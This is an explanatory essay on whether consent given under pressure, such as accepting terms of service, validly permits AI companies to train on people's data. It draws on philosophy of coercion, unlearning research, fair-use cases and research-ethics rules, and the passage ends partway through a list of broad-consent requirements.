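# Consent Given Under Pressure and the Use of Data to Train AI

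## What consent does, and what AI training asks people to agree to

Consent under pressure is agreement people give because refusing would have bad consequences, because time is short, or because the agreement is part of a package they cannot easily turn down. Doctors, judges and philosophers have long argued about when such agreement still counts. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI) companies, which train their systems on writing, pictures, recordings and conversations that other people produced, and often defend the practice by pointing to those people's agreement. Much of that agreement is in terms of service. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) explain in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* that developers have already harvested what is public online, so they are turning to privately held data, and companies "have been quietly changing their terms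 of service" to permit training on it.

Whether such agreement justifies the training depends on what consent does in general, and on what people are agreeing to in this case.

### Valid consent and its conditions

In *Why does duress undermine consent?* (2019), the philosopher Tom Dougherty calls consent valid when it releases someone from a duty owed to the person who consents. His example is a hairdresser, who ordinarily has a duty not to cut a stranger's hair. A customer who asks for a trim releases the hairdresser from that duty. If the customer agrees because the hairdresser threatens them with the scissors, the duty remains and the consent is invalid. Healey's *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* (2022) describes the same structure for private information and property, which other people must leave alone until the person concerned gives voluntary and informed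 consent.

The duty is owed to a particular person, and breaching it wrongs that person. They may demand beforehand that it be kept, and may expect an apology or compensation afterwards if it isn't. One person's consent therefore doesn't waive a duty owed to somebody else, unless they have authority to act for that person. In AI training, the consent-receiver, meaning the party that relies on the consent, is usually the developer.

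Criminal lawyers and bioethicists use the word "consent" differently. Criminal lawyers commonly reserve it for agreement that succeeds in changing what others may do, as Dougherty notes in a second article, *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*. Bioethicists distinguish valid from invalid consent, so a person can consent without changing what others may do. This report follows the bioethicists' usage, which is more convenient here, so "the users consented" leaves open whether their consent was valid.

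Bioethicists have worked out the usual conditions for consent in the most detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives three: the person has the capacity to decide, has adequate information, and chooses voluntarily. It adds that medical consent seems to need some outward expression, which can range from signing a form to not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe.

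Capacity is the least controversial condition for valid consent, though the person asking for consent can impair it. Dougherty imagines a physician who gives a patient a sedative that dulls concern about risk, then proposes an operation.

How much a person must understand is a harder question, because patients regularly misunderstand what their doctors tell them. If valid consent requires full understanding, a great deal of medical consent is invalid. Some philosophers therefore require only that the person or organization seeking consent take reasonable steps to disclose the facts. Dougherty argues that consent fails when it results from their failure to disclose something they had a duty to disclose. For example, a physician who never mentions that removing the prostate causes sterility cannot rely on the signed form. Millum and Bromwich, in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*,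 require people to understand only that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. A user who clicks "accept" on a long update without noticing the clause about AI training fails even this modest standard, because they do not know what the click permits.

According to *Consent* (Simmons, 1998), agreement is not voluntary if it comes from coercion, exploitation or unfair bargaining advantage. Hardly anyone disputes this about coercion, but unequal bargaining power is more contentious because it is present in nearly every agreement between an individual and a large company.

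It can be unclear whether silence counts as the outward act of consent. Some bioethicists accept "presumed consent" for organ donation, under which people count as donors unless they object. Critics call this a fiction wherever no convention makes silence a sign of agreement. The same doubt applies to settings that allow AI training unless the user turns them off. Dougherty's encyclopedia entry *Consent* (2021) notes that philosophers also disagree about whether a mental attitude alone could amount to consent. That dispute matters little for a developer's purposes, because a developer sees only outward behaviour.

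### Lawful, enforceable, or a wrong to someone

A developer that points to consent may be answering any of three questions, which often have different answers: whether using the data is lawful, whether a court would hold the person to the agreement, and whether the use wrongs anyone.

European Union regulators accept that a developer may sometimes process personal data for AI without consent, on the ground of "legitimate interests", as Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues report in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*. India's data protection law has no such ground. According to Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a company there that wants to train on its existing customer data must obtain fresh consent, anonymise the data or not use them. Training on the same customer records could thus be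 lawful in the EU but not in India, though it is hard to believe that the customer's moral claim differs too.

Whether an agreement can be enforced is a separate question from whether the consent to it was valid. As Simmons points out, courts in most legal systems refuse to enforce an agreement to become a slave, however willingly someone signed it. A participant in medical research can give valid consent, so that the researcher does no wrong by drawing blood on Monday, and still be free to leave the study on Tuesday. Conversely, a court may enforce terms that a customer never read.

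The remaining question is whether the use wrongs anyone, which is narrower than whether it is justified overall. In Dougherty's example, a person kicks a bystander because a gunman will otherwise shoot. The kick is justified, but the bystander still has a complaint, and the kicker owes an apology. A developer might likewise show that its model does enough good to justify training on people's data without permission, and those people could accept the reasoning and still have a complaint. Valid consent removes the complaint, so it is worth more to a developer than a favourable balance of benefits, and the standard for claiming it should be higher.

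### What training does with the data

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how developers gather material to train generative models. They download web pages with automated tools or take them from ready-made collections such as Common Crawl, which holds over 250 billion pages. Scraped web text supplied 82 percent of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model. "Publicly available" here means only that the material was on the internet. The Pile, a dataset that several developers have used, includes 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. The developers of one image generator trained it on two billion captioned pictures. Developers also use their own customers' data, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and buy licences from publishers and data brokers.

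People whose material is scraped usually have no chance to agree to it. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) observes that scraping gives them no notice, and so no chance to refuse. Website owners can post a file called robots.txt, which tells automated crawlers whether they may visit, but compliance is voluntary. The file also cannot allow a crawler to index a site for search while forbidding it to collect the same material for training, a limit that Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025) treats as a main defect.

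Once developers have the material, they copy it repeatedly as they move it between storage systems, convert formats and filter out unwanted parts. Cleaning sometimes removes the name of the author or owner, which makes it harder to find out later whom to ask for permission. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start at random values. The training software feeds in an example, measures how far the model's output is from the expected one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole dataset. Each post or recording slightly changes the same numbers that every other example changes.

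AI companies told the Copyright Office that a finished model contains no copy of its training data. Publishers replied with examples of models producing their texts word for word. The scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whom the Office cites, reconcile the two positions by arguing that the patterns in a model's weights may be very general or very specific, and that a sufficiently specific pattern is the training data. Researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 on Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." After "Colorless," the model gave "green" a probability of 20 percent, then gave each remaining word more than 90 percent. Other researchers found that one model had memorised at least one percent of the Pile, a dataset of over 200 million documents. That share is small, but it still matters to people whose documents are in it.

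The difficulty of undoing training matters most for consent. Deleting a record from a dataset is straightforward, as *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes, but a developer that has already trained on the record must also remove its trace from the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on the loose use of the term "machine unlearning", gives the strict test. After the removal, the model should be practically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on everything except that record.

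Retraining from scratch meets the test, but *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls it computationally infeasible in most cases for large models. A developer can reduce the computation by splitting the data into shards and retraining only the affected part, but only if it set up the training that way from the start. The alternative is to adjust the finished model. Two researchers tried this with the *Harry Potter* books, and later work found residual traces, according to *Unlearning What Matters* (2026). The goal of a method is also not always clear. *Position* objects that "unlearning" refers both to attempts to match a retrained model and to attempts only to change what a system outputs under certain prompts.

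Pistilli and Trevelin suspect that some trace of a person's data may remain even after full retraining. That seems too strong if the developer retrains the model from scratch without the data, unless the new training set includes text that the old model generated. But they are right that people cannot withdraw consent as quickly as they give it. Withdrawal is even harder once a developer releases a model's weights, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. The Copyright Office reported over six million downloads of one version of Llama 3 in a single month, and other companies have trained Llama 3 further to build their own products.

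A user who agrees to AI training and later objects can usually keep new data out of future models, but can do little else. In this respect, agreeing to training is more like giving something away than joining a study that one can leave. Because a hurried agreement is hard to reverse, the conditions under which people agree matter more than they otherwise would.

Several people may have claims over the same item. In an audiobook of a memoir, the narrator has a claim over the voice, the author over the text, and the author's relatives over the facts about their own lives. The relatives may keep their claim after training. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded in its 2024 opinion on AI models that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous.

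### The argument from consent

Spelled out, the defence that "people consented" has five premises:

- P1: Without consent, this use of the data would wrong the person.
- P2: That person consented.
- P3: The consent is valid.
- P4: The consent covers this use.
- P5: The use infringes nobody else's claims.
- Conclusion: The use wrongs nobody.

P1 is the reason the developer needs consent. Where P1 is false, the developer owes the person no duty that consent would have to lift, so it doesn't matter whether anyone signed anything. P1 looks false for a novel whose author died centuries ago, and it is hard to deny for private messages. People dispute it for most material between these two cases, especially published books and public web pages.

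In the United States, the legal side of that dispute concerns fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Two federal trial judges ruled on AI training in June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each decision was closely tied to the facts of its case. The *Bartz* judge assessed training on books separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated copies. On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a judgment against Ross Intelligence, a startup that built an AI search tool using material derived from Westlaw's legal summaries. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes it as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

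Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, takes the decision as a warning to the makers of chatbots and image generators. Madigan writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, and the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reports that the question was still open as of November 5, 2026. A final ruling would settle what is lawful and provide some evidence about P1, but it would not decide P1, which is a moral claim.

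Consent is only one possible ground for training. A developer may rely on fair use, on legitimate interests, or on the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, which permits text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out. It may also argue that the benefits are large and the burden on each person is small. Similarly, someone who favours counting people as organ donors by default can defend the policy by the lives it saves, without pretending that those who died without stating a choice had agreed. A developer can be equally open about its reasons, but it should not then also claim that people consented to the use of their data.

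Each of the remaining premises can fail on its own. P4, on scope, is the doubtful premise in Pistilli and Trevelin's example of a voice actor who records for a text-to-speech system and permits its use in audiobooks. The resulting model could be used to make the same voice endorse a politician or recite hate speech. SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, has signed agreements with two AI voice companies that give actors some say over such uses, though Pistilli and Trevelin doubt how much these agreements protect them. P5, on other people's claims, fails when a user who has agreed to training types a friend's diagnosis into a chatbot, because the friend has not agreed.

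Pressure is mainly relevant to P3. Someone who clicks "accept" to avoid losing an account and ten years of messages has certainly consented, so P2 is true. Whether that consent released the developer from any obligation depends on what the person would have lost by refusing, and on whether anyone was entitled to impose that loss.

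## When pressure makes consent invalid

Dougherty compares two cases in which a guest pressures the owner of a nightclub close to ruin to let them into the VIP area. In Boycott, the guest threatens to stop coming. In Slander, the guest threatens to spread false rumours. Either would cost the club $1,000 in profit, which the owner cannot afford to lose, so the owner gives in both times. Dougherty judges the owner's consent valid in Boycott and invalid in Slander, although the owner has the same reason to give in.

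If that judgement is right, the strength of the pressure cannot by itself make consent invalid. Someone who agrees to AI training for fear of losing an account may feel great pressure and still give valid consent. Dougherty writes about duress, which is pressure that works by attaching a penalty to refusal. In the cases that follow, the penalty comes from the party receiving consent.

### Explanations that fail

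The most natural explanation, that duress makes consent involuntary, does not distinguish the two cases. In both, the owner compares a loss of $1,000 with an unwelcome guest and chooses the guest. Some philosophers use "voluntary" to mean "free from coercion". The owner in Slander does not act voluntarily in that sense, but this only repeats that the owner is under duress and does not explain why duress matters. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd proposed that duress excuses people from responsibility for their consent, but the owner is responsible for the decision in both cases.

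Perhaps Slander is different because the guest is manipulating the owner. Bromwich and Millum have proposed something similar, that consent fails when someone else controls the decision. Dougherty replies with a case called Warning. Angry knows that they will lose control and smash Victim's glasses unless Victim agrees to be pinched, and warns Victim out of concern. Angry is not trying to control anybody, yet Victim's consent to the pinch is invalid. In Reputation, Menace does not even give a warning. Fearful agrees to a pinch after hearing from a reliable source that Menace smashes the glasses of people who refuse. Critics of a company's terms therefore don't need to prove that the company meant to pressure anyone.

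Another explanation is that consent is invalid when the threatened penalty would violate the rights of the person consenting. This covers threats to smash glasses or spread false rumours, but not Distant Bomb, in which a terrorist threatens to blow up a city centre unless a farmer accepts a pinch. The explosion would violate the rights of people in the city, not the farmer's, yet the farmer's consent is still invalid.

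The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil gives a broader explanation: consent fails when someone has taken away an option that the consenting person had a right to, such as refusing the pinch and keeping the glasses. This covers the bomb case, because the farmer has a right to decide about a pinch without lives depending on it. But it gives the wrong answer in some cases of third-party duress, where the penalty comes from someone other than the person receiving consent.

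### The Complaint Principle

Dougherty keeps the idea that the pressure must be illegitimate, and considers what the two parties could say to each other afterwards. Suppose Bully threatens to smash Victim's glasses unless Victim agrees to be pinched. Victim agrees, and Bully pinches Victim. If Victim complains, Bully can answer that Victim consented. Victim can reply that Bully got the consent through a threat that itself wronged Victim, so Bully cannot rely on it. This reply succeeds, so Victim's complaint about the pinch stands.

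Dougherty turns this exchange into the Complaint Principle. For pressure from the consent-receiver, it makes consent invalid when three conditions hold:

- The person consents only because the consent-receiver is imposing a penalty on refusal.
- The person has a legitimate complaint against the consent-receiver for making the penalty depend on refusal.
- That complaint concerns the way the penalty changes the person's incentives for refusing.

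The first draft of the principle lacked the last condition, and two variants of Boycott show why Dougherty added it. In Humiliation, the guest is the owner's spouse, and the threat to stay away humiliates the owner. In Promise, the guest has promised never to make even legitimate threats and then makes one. The owner has a grievance in both cases, but Dougherty thinks the consent is still valid because the grievance is not about the incentives. This is easy to accept for Humiliation but less clear for Promise, because someone who promises not to make threats has promised not to change the other person's incentives.

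In later drafts, Dougherty extended the principle to third-party duress and added an exception for people who sincerely authorise a bystander to act for them.

The word "only" in the first condition matters because a threat doesn't invalidate consent that would have been given anyway. Suppose someone has decided to let their sister stay in the spare room, and a villain then threatens to harm them if they change their mind. If the threat makes no difference to the decision, the sister does nothing wrong by staying. Similarly, a user who would gladly have contributed to AI training gives valid consent even if the company also made an illegitimate threat.

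The second condition is about making the penalty depend on refusal, which can be wrong even if the penalty is not. Dougherty's example is a politician who has sent a racist email. The recipient may give the email to the press because the public has an interest in knowing about it, but it would be wrong to offer to keep quiet in return for seeing the politician naked. Dougherty admits to having no full explanation of why the politician has a complaint about this offer. More generally, the principle depends on a separate account of which threats are wrong, so on its own it can show where a company's terms might be at fault, but not whether they are.

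Dougherty also sets no minimum severity for the penalty. Many people would add that consent fails only if the person could not reasonably have resisted. Kiener gives a reason for such a threshold in the encyclopedia article *Coercion*. A threat to break someone's windows may be too slight to invalidate a contract, because the victim may have another way out or be able to claim compensation later. Dougherty accepts a threshold for people who plead duress as a defence for their own wrongdoing, since we expect people to put up with a lot before they harm others. But that reason does not apply to someone who gives in over their own body or property, because they are not asking to be excused for anything.

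### Hard circumstances, threats and offers

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer denied that hard circumstances alone remove the power to consent. Steel and Wendler (2022) defend this point in *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* with the example of a patient who will die of cancer without surgery. The patient has no acceptable alternative and may have little sense of control over the decision, but still gives valid consent, and the surgeon does nothing wrong by operating. If a lack of acceptable alternatives made consent invalid, surgeons could not get valid consent from patients who would die without surgery.

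Wertheimer explains this by defining coercion as threatening to deprive someone of something they have a moral or legal right to unless they do something. Nobody has a right to survive cancer without surgery, so the surgeon makes no such threat. In Steel and Wendler's example, a charity worker who refuses to serve an eligible person at a soup kitchen unless they bring a bottle of wine coerces them, because they have a right to the meal. Someone who offers to cook for a visiting acquaintance on the same condition does not, because the acquaintance has no right to dinner at their house.

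On the common view, threats can coerce and offers cannot. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is one to make them better off if they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that the two have the same logical form. A mugger and a drug company could both say "your money or your life." To tell them apart, we have to compare each proposal with a baseline, the situation the person would otherwise be in. Without the proposal, the mugger's victim would be safe and the drug company's customer would be dying.

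Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article began the modern debate, took the baseline to be the normal or expected course of events. But "expected" can mean what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip a beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with the usual morning, but a threat compared with how the slave ought to be treated. Nozick used whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers, so he counted the proposal as a threat. The philosopher Michael Gorr proposed letting preferences settle every case, but then an electric company that cuts off customers who don't pay their bills would be coercing them, because they would prefer free electricity.

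What usually happens is also an unreliable guide to whether pressure is coercive. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on Harry Frankfurt's reply to Nozick, gives the example of a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant is only making them a poorer offer.

Under Wertheimer's moral baseline, a proposal coerces a person if it would leave them worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice except to give in. *Payment in challenge studies* argues that, on this test, it is hard to see how paying people to join a study could coerce them. The disadvantage of a moral baseline is that we must know what people have a right to before we can say whether anyone has coerced them. For AI services, the two sides disagree mostly about what people have a right to.

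### Rival accounts and milder pressure

Some philosophers think we can recognise coercion without first settling questions of right and wrong. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce the suspect, although the threat is legitimate. Joel Feinberg defined coercion by how harmful the coerced person finds the alternatives and how much psychological pressure they feel. Scott Anderson defined it as one person's use of a significant difference in power to limit what another can do. These accounts fit ordinary speech about the police and the state. But Kiener reports that their defenders often admit the accounts cannot directly explain when coercion makes consent invalid, and that doing so may require some kind of value judgement.

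Ferzan (2018), in *Consent and Coercion*, argues that people who disagree about coercion are often answering different questions. Some ask whether the person's choice was too constrained to count as waiving a right, while others ask whether the coercer acted wrongfully. Ferzan holds that a wrongful coercer cannot rely on the consent even if the other person gave it freely enough, just as a court will not let people profit from their own wrongs. On this view, a company that wrongfully extracted consent could not defend its use of that consent by showing that its users had made a reasonably free choice.

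The cases so far assume that people know what will happen if they refuse, but users often don't. Dougherty (2020), in *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, proposes the Subjective Principle for such cases. Consent is invalid if the person gives it because they believe that refusing will, or might, bring a penalty, and that penalty would be illegitimate. A person who dances at gunpoint is equally coerced whether or not the gun is loaded. Vagueness can even help a coercer, because the victim complies to be safe and the coercer can later deny having made a threat.

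The Subjective Principle applies only to penalties that would in fact be illegitimate. A coach is entitled to threaten to drop a player who refuses a steroid test, so the player's consent to the test is valid even if the player wrongly believes that the coach has no right to make the threat.

The principle is hard on people who receive consent in good faith, because they may not have caused the fear or known about it. Dougherty accepts this consequence and does not claim to have a conclusive argument. A developer with millions of users will always have some who wrongly expect a penalty for declining. But it can easily reduce their number by stating next to the "decline" button exactly what will happen to people who press it.

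Social norms can also pressure people into consenting. *Social constraints on sexual consent* (Dougherty, 2022) discusses people who agree to sex because they think it would be rude to refuse. Such consent doesn't justify going ahead if the person had a right to refuse without being thought rude, unless they have sincerely expressed that, of the options open to their partner, they most prefer going ahead. A milder form of this pressure arises when the host of a video call asks whether anyone minds an AI tool that records the meeting and keeps the audio for training. Some participants stay silent because they would seem difficult if they objected, though they have a right to object without that consequence.

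It would be odd to treat that silence like agreement at gunpoint. *Consent under Duress* (Dougherty, 2024) addresses this kind of problem by combining two approaches. The "expansive" approach counts more conduct as misconduct, including some cases of acting on consent that people gave under minor duress, because of social norms, or because of a penalty they only imagined. The "scalar" approach treats consent as more invalid the more severe the duress. The scalar approach needs the expansive one to bring in minor cases, and it separates those cases from terrible acts.

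If consent can be more or less valid, then P3, the premise that the consent is valid, can be partly true. Suppose users agree to training to avoid a small but illegitimate penalty. Their agreement would make the training less wrong than taking the data without asking, but it would not show that the training wrongs nobody.

### "Agree to training or lose the service"

Suppose a messaging company announces that it will close the accounts of users who do not let it train AI models on their messages. The argument that this is like Boycott is that nobody has a right to a particular company's service, just as the club owner has no right to a particular guest's custom. The company may therefore stop providing the service, or ask for something in return. A landlord who lets a tenant move in for rent consents validly, and asking for data instead of money does not change the structure of the exchange.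 A user who agrees may be under pressure, but has no legitimate complaint about it, so the Complaint Principle does not make the consent invalid.

The argument is strong for someone deciding whether to open an account, who is like the acquaintance with the bottle of wine. Its weakest step is assuming that a company that may withhold a service may also attach any condition to it. Dougherty's blackmailer may publish the email but may not demand to see the politician naked in return for silence. In Kiener's example, an employer may tell staff to do their jobs or be fired, but not to sleep with the boss or be fired. A company's condition must likewise be something suitable to ask for in return for the service.

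Medical research has a close parallel in clinical trials, many of which require participants to let researchers keep their leftover blood or tissue for future studies. The US Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees the rules on human research subjects, decided that a trial offering a prospect of medical benefit cannot require this for unrelated research, and called such a requirement coercive.

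Steel and Wendler think the decision is mistaken. Trials impose many conditions that have nothing to do with their scientific question, such as taking off a metal wedding ring before a scan or coming to the clinic at set times. In their view, a condition is acceptable if it helps to meet the ethical requirements of research, including social value, without hindering any of them, and participants then have no right to join the trial without it. They also cite data suggesting that 4 to 40 percent of people would refuse to let researchers use their samples in this way. An optional request would therefore often be enough, and they defend the mandatory version for studies that need samples from nearly everyone.

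The office's decision determines what American researchers may require, so only Steel and Wendler's ethical argument could carry over to AI. AI developers can use only part of that argument, because it depends on clinical research already having to meet other requirements, including independent review and a favourable balance of risks and benefits. A company that sets its own terms would need another way to show that its demand serves more than its own interests. It would also have to explain why it could not make permission optional and train on data from those who agree.

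Critics of the Boycott comparison also argue that users depend on these services, as when a freelancer finds all their clients through one platform. Feinberg held that an offer can coerce someone whose only alternative is unacceptable, even if the person making the offer did not create the need. In his example, a millionaire will pay for the treatment a poor woman's child needs to survive, on the condition that she has sex with him. But much of what is repellent here is the millionaire's demand, since a cancer patient can be just as desperate and still give valid consent to surgery.

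Philosophers have had a similar dispute about employment. *Coercive Wage Offers* explains that if offers cannot coerce, then employers do not coerce workers into accepting jobs, and that this implication has led some philosophers to defend the idea of coercive offers. Dependence alone does not seem enough to make consent invalid. It matters more whether the company makes extra demands because it knows that the freelancer cannot leave. Dougherty suggests, without developing the idea, that with exploitative offers we should first ask whether the person has a complaint about receiving the offer at all.

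Lock-in gives users a better case because the company has made it harder to leave. The philosopher David Zimmerman argued that an offer can be coercive if the person making it actively prevents the other from getting something better. His example is someone who offers a poorly paid job while preventing the worker from looking for another. A company does much the same if it stops users from exporting their contacts and then offers continued access in return for the right to train AI on their data.

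Users also have a strong complaint if refusing means losing their old messages and photographs. The company may be free to stop carrying new messages, but threatening to destroy what users have written or photographed is closer to threatening to smash their glasses. If people who refuse can first download everything they have stored, they lose only future service, and the case again resembles Boycott. A company that wants to rely on its users' consent therefore has good reason to let them download their data.

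A dominant company is also unlike the guest in Boycott, who is one customer among many. On Anderson's definition, the company may coerce users just by using its power to narrow their options, but that would not by itself show that their consent is invalid. If the company became dominant because its service was better, it is more like the only surgeon in town. If it shut out its rivals, it has taken options away from its users, as Zimmerman's employer did.

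It is harder to judge whether consent is valid when every provider demands permission to train. Users then cannot find a service without training, although no single company has removed that option. Dougherty leaves open whether such structural pressures invalidate consent, and suggests asking which parts of their social environment people must accept when they consent and which they may complain about. Not every background injustice can make consent invalid. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, warns that a great many ordinary transactions would otherwise count as coerced, because the conditions behind them are not perfectly just.

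The fourth reply concerns companies that change their terms after people have come to rely on the service. The company can compare itself to Frankfurt's merchant, who only makes a poorer offer when he raises prices. This is a fair answer if the company never led users to expect anything else. But if it attracted them by promising that they could use the service without anyone training on their messages, they have a claim to the service on those terms, and closing their accounts for refusing the new ones would break the promise.

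The messaging company's case differs from Promise, where the owner's consent is valid although the guest broke a promise. The guest had promised only to make no threats, and remained free to stay away from the club. The company had promised what it now threatens to take away, so the loss of the account is an illegitimate penalty, and the complaint is about incentives, as the Complaint Principle requires. If the company had made no promise, users who have built their working lives around the service would have a weaker complaint. That complaint grows stronger the more the company encouraged them to do so, and the less time it gives them to move.

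### When pressure shapes the preference

Pressure can also change what people want, so that they agree willingly without being threatened. In an example from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA, a host offers a visitor an ornament because the host always wants other people to have what they want. The host formed this preference in a family that punished them whenever they sought something for their own enjoyment. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for the visitor to take the ornament, though less wrong than taking it without an offer. In another example, a patient agrees to risky surgery because their society has taught them that only productive lives have value. The surgeon who operates does not act well, although the patient sincerely wants the operation.

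These preferences are genuine and their content isn't disturbing, so the problem must be how the person acquired them. Outside influence alone can't be the problem, because it shapes nearly everything we want. Pettigrew suggests that pressure must be strong, social and unjust to cause the problem, and that even then, whether it does depends on how it worked.

In his third example, Holt never wanted children but has one to escape social penalties and a partner's demands. Raising the child changes how Holt sees parenthood, and play that used to seem dull becomes a way to bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, that consent is fully effective, because the new preference came from close attention to parenthood itself, which left Holt room to judge. The family that punished self-interest left little such room, and the society that praised only productive lives gave the patient no other way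 to think.

Many people say they don't mind companies using their data. Some have thought about it, and others may have stopped minding because objecting never achieved anything. On Pettigrew's account, the second group's consent is doubtful only if unjust pressure caused their indifference, which would be hard to prove for any particular user. Enoch's warning applies here too, since few people formed all their preferences under just conditions. The doubt is strongest when the company itself has kept people from learning about alternatives, for instance by telling them that no useful service can work without training on their conversations.

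Some users will be more like Holt. They agree to training to keep their accounts, then use the improved assistant for a year and come to value what their data helped build. If the company asks again, their consent may be fully valid. But if the original threat was illegitimate, their first consent was invalid, and the company will already have trained on a year of their messages.

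## Research ethics: voluntary participation and its limits

Medical researchers have worked under written rules about pressure for much longer than AI companies have. After the Second World War, judges at Nuremberg tried doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and the code that came out of the trial made voluntary consent essential. In the United States, researchers in the Tuskegee syphilis study withheld effective treatment from rural black men long after other patients could get it, to avoid interrupting the study. A 1974 law created a national commission to identify ethical principles for research on human beings. The commission published them in 1979 as the Belmont Report, which the US Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS, still publishes alongside its regulations.

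### Coercion and undue influence

The commission divided informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. To meet the information requirement, researchers must explain a study's purpose, procedures, risks and expected benefits, and tell people that they may ask questions and leave at any time. The commission suggested disclosing enough for a "reasonable volunteer", who knows that taking part is not necessary for their own care, to decide whether to help. Researchers must also find out whether people have understood, and this obligation grows with the risk. The duty to check understanding goes further than Dougherty's duty to disclose. The commission treated haste as a problem of comprehension, because people with too little time to think may not understand what they are agreeing to.

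The commission considers consent voluntary only if it is free of coercion and undue influence. Coercion occurs when one person intentionally presents another with "an overt threat of harm" to obtain compliance. Undue influence occurs when someone offers "an excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward or other overture" for the same purpose. A reward that is normally acceptable can become undue influence if the person offered it is especially vulnerable.

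The Belmont Report does not entirely separate coercion from undue influence. One of its examples of undue influence is threatening to withdraw health services that a person has a right to, which looks like a plain threat of harm. The *Informed Consent FAQs* from HHS's Office for Human Research Protections use almost the same example for coercion, and they widen the definition of coercion to include implicit threats. Under this definition, a company could coerce its users with a vague notice that "some features may be unavailable" to those who decline, provided it meant the notice as a threat and users had a right to those features.

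OHRP's guidance also covers pressure without any reward. Patients may feel obliged to join a study run by their own doctor, and students may feel pressure to join if everyone else in the class is taking part. In another example, an investigator offers psychology students extra credit for participating. If that is the only way to earn extra credit, the investigator is unduly influencing them. Offering comparable ways to earn it that don't involve research largely removes the problem. A platform that shows artists' work to more people only if the artists permit AI training is in much the same position as the investigator who offers no alternative.

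Every decision is influenced by something, so researchers still need a way to tell which influences make consent involuntary. Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman (2009), in *Voluntariness of Consent to Research*, drew a test from the law of informed consent. A decision is involuntary only if an influence that is external, intentional and illegitimate causes it. A spouse may say "join this treatment study or I'm leaving," because spouses are generally free to end a marriage. A doctor may not threaten to stop treating a patient who declines, because the doctor has taken on a duty to that patient. Poverty doesn't make a decision involuntary under this test, since nobody intends it as a means of getting consent. If it did, researchers could not enrol any poor person.

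Appelbaum and colleagues' test matches Dougherty's Complaint Principle on legitimacy and causation, but not on intention. Suppose a user accepts AI training because they wrongly believe the company will otherwise delete their account. Dougherty would count the consent as invalid if that deletion would be illegitimate. For Appelbaum and colleagues, the choice is not legally involuntary, because nobody applied pressure, but it is still ethically troubling. They suggest that investigators look for and correct such mistakes before obtaining consent. AI developers can do this too, whichever account of validity is right.

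### Refusal under the Common Rule

American regulators turned the commission's principles into binding requirements in the Common Rule, the shared policy of HHS and 15 other federal departments and agencies. They first published it in 1991 and revised it heavily in 2017. Before a study begins, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve the research and how researchers will seek consent.

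Section 46.116 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) sets out the consent requirements. Researchers must give people enough opportunity to consider whether to take part, and must minimise the possibility of coercion or undue influence. They must also state that participation is voluntary and that refusal brings "no penalty or loss of benefits to which the subject is otherwise entitled." The same applies to people who join and later leave.

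The words "otherwise entitled" limit the promise that people who refuse will not lose benefits. Patients who refuse to join a drug trial may lose their only chance of getting the drug, because they had no right to it, but researchers may not take away the ordinary care they would have received anyway. In effect, the regulation applies Wertheimer's moral baseline. If users have no right to an account, a messaging company could close the accounts of those who refuse and still truthfully say that they lose nothing they are entitled to, so the statement protects users only once someone has settled what the company owes them.

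A research consent form may not contain language through which participants give up, or appear to give up, any of their legal rights, or release researchers from liability for negligence. A review board can approve a form that omits some of the usual information, but not one that breaks this ban. Terms of service often do what the ban forbids, because the same document that permits a company to use people's content also limits its liability and sends disputes to private arbitration. A research participant agrees to take part in the study but keeps any legal claim over how the researchers conduct it.

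### Broad consent for later uses

Training resembles what research regulators call secondary research, the reuse of data collected for another purpose. Under the older version of the rule, a researcher whose original consent forms did not cover a new study had to find the participants and ask again, get a waiver from the review board, or remove the identifying details. The 2017 revision added "broad consent", which lets people agree in advance to the storage and later research use of their identifiable data or tissue.

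To make up for the missing detail about future studies, regulators set extra conditions, and a review board may not drop or change any that apply. Besides the usual information on risks, benefits, confidentiality and the right to refuse, researchers must tell people:

- what types of research may follow, in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the studies that actually take place
- which data or samples researchers may use, whether they may share them, and what types of institutions may receive them
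- how long researchers may keep and use the material, even if the answer is indefinitely
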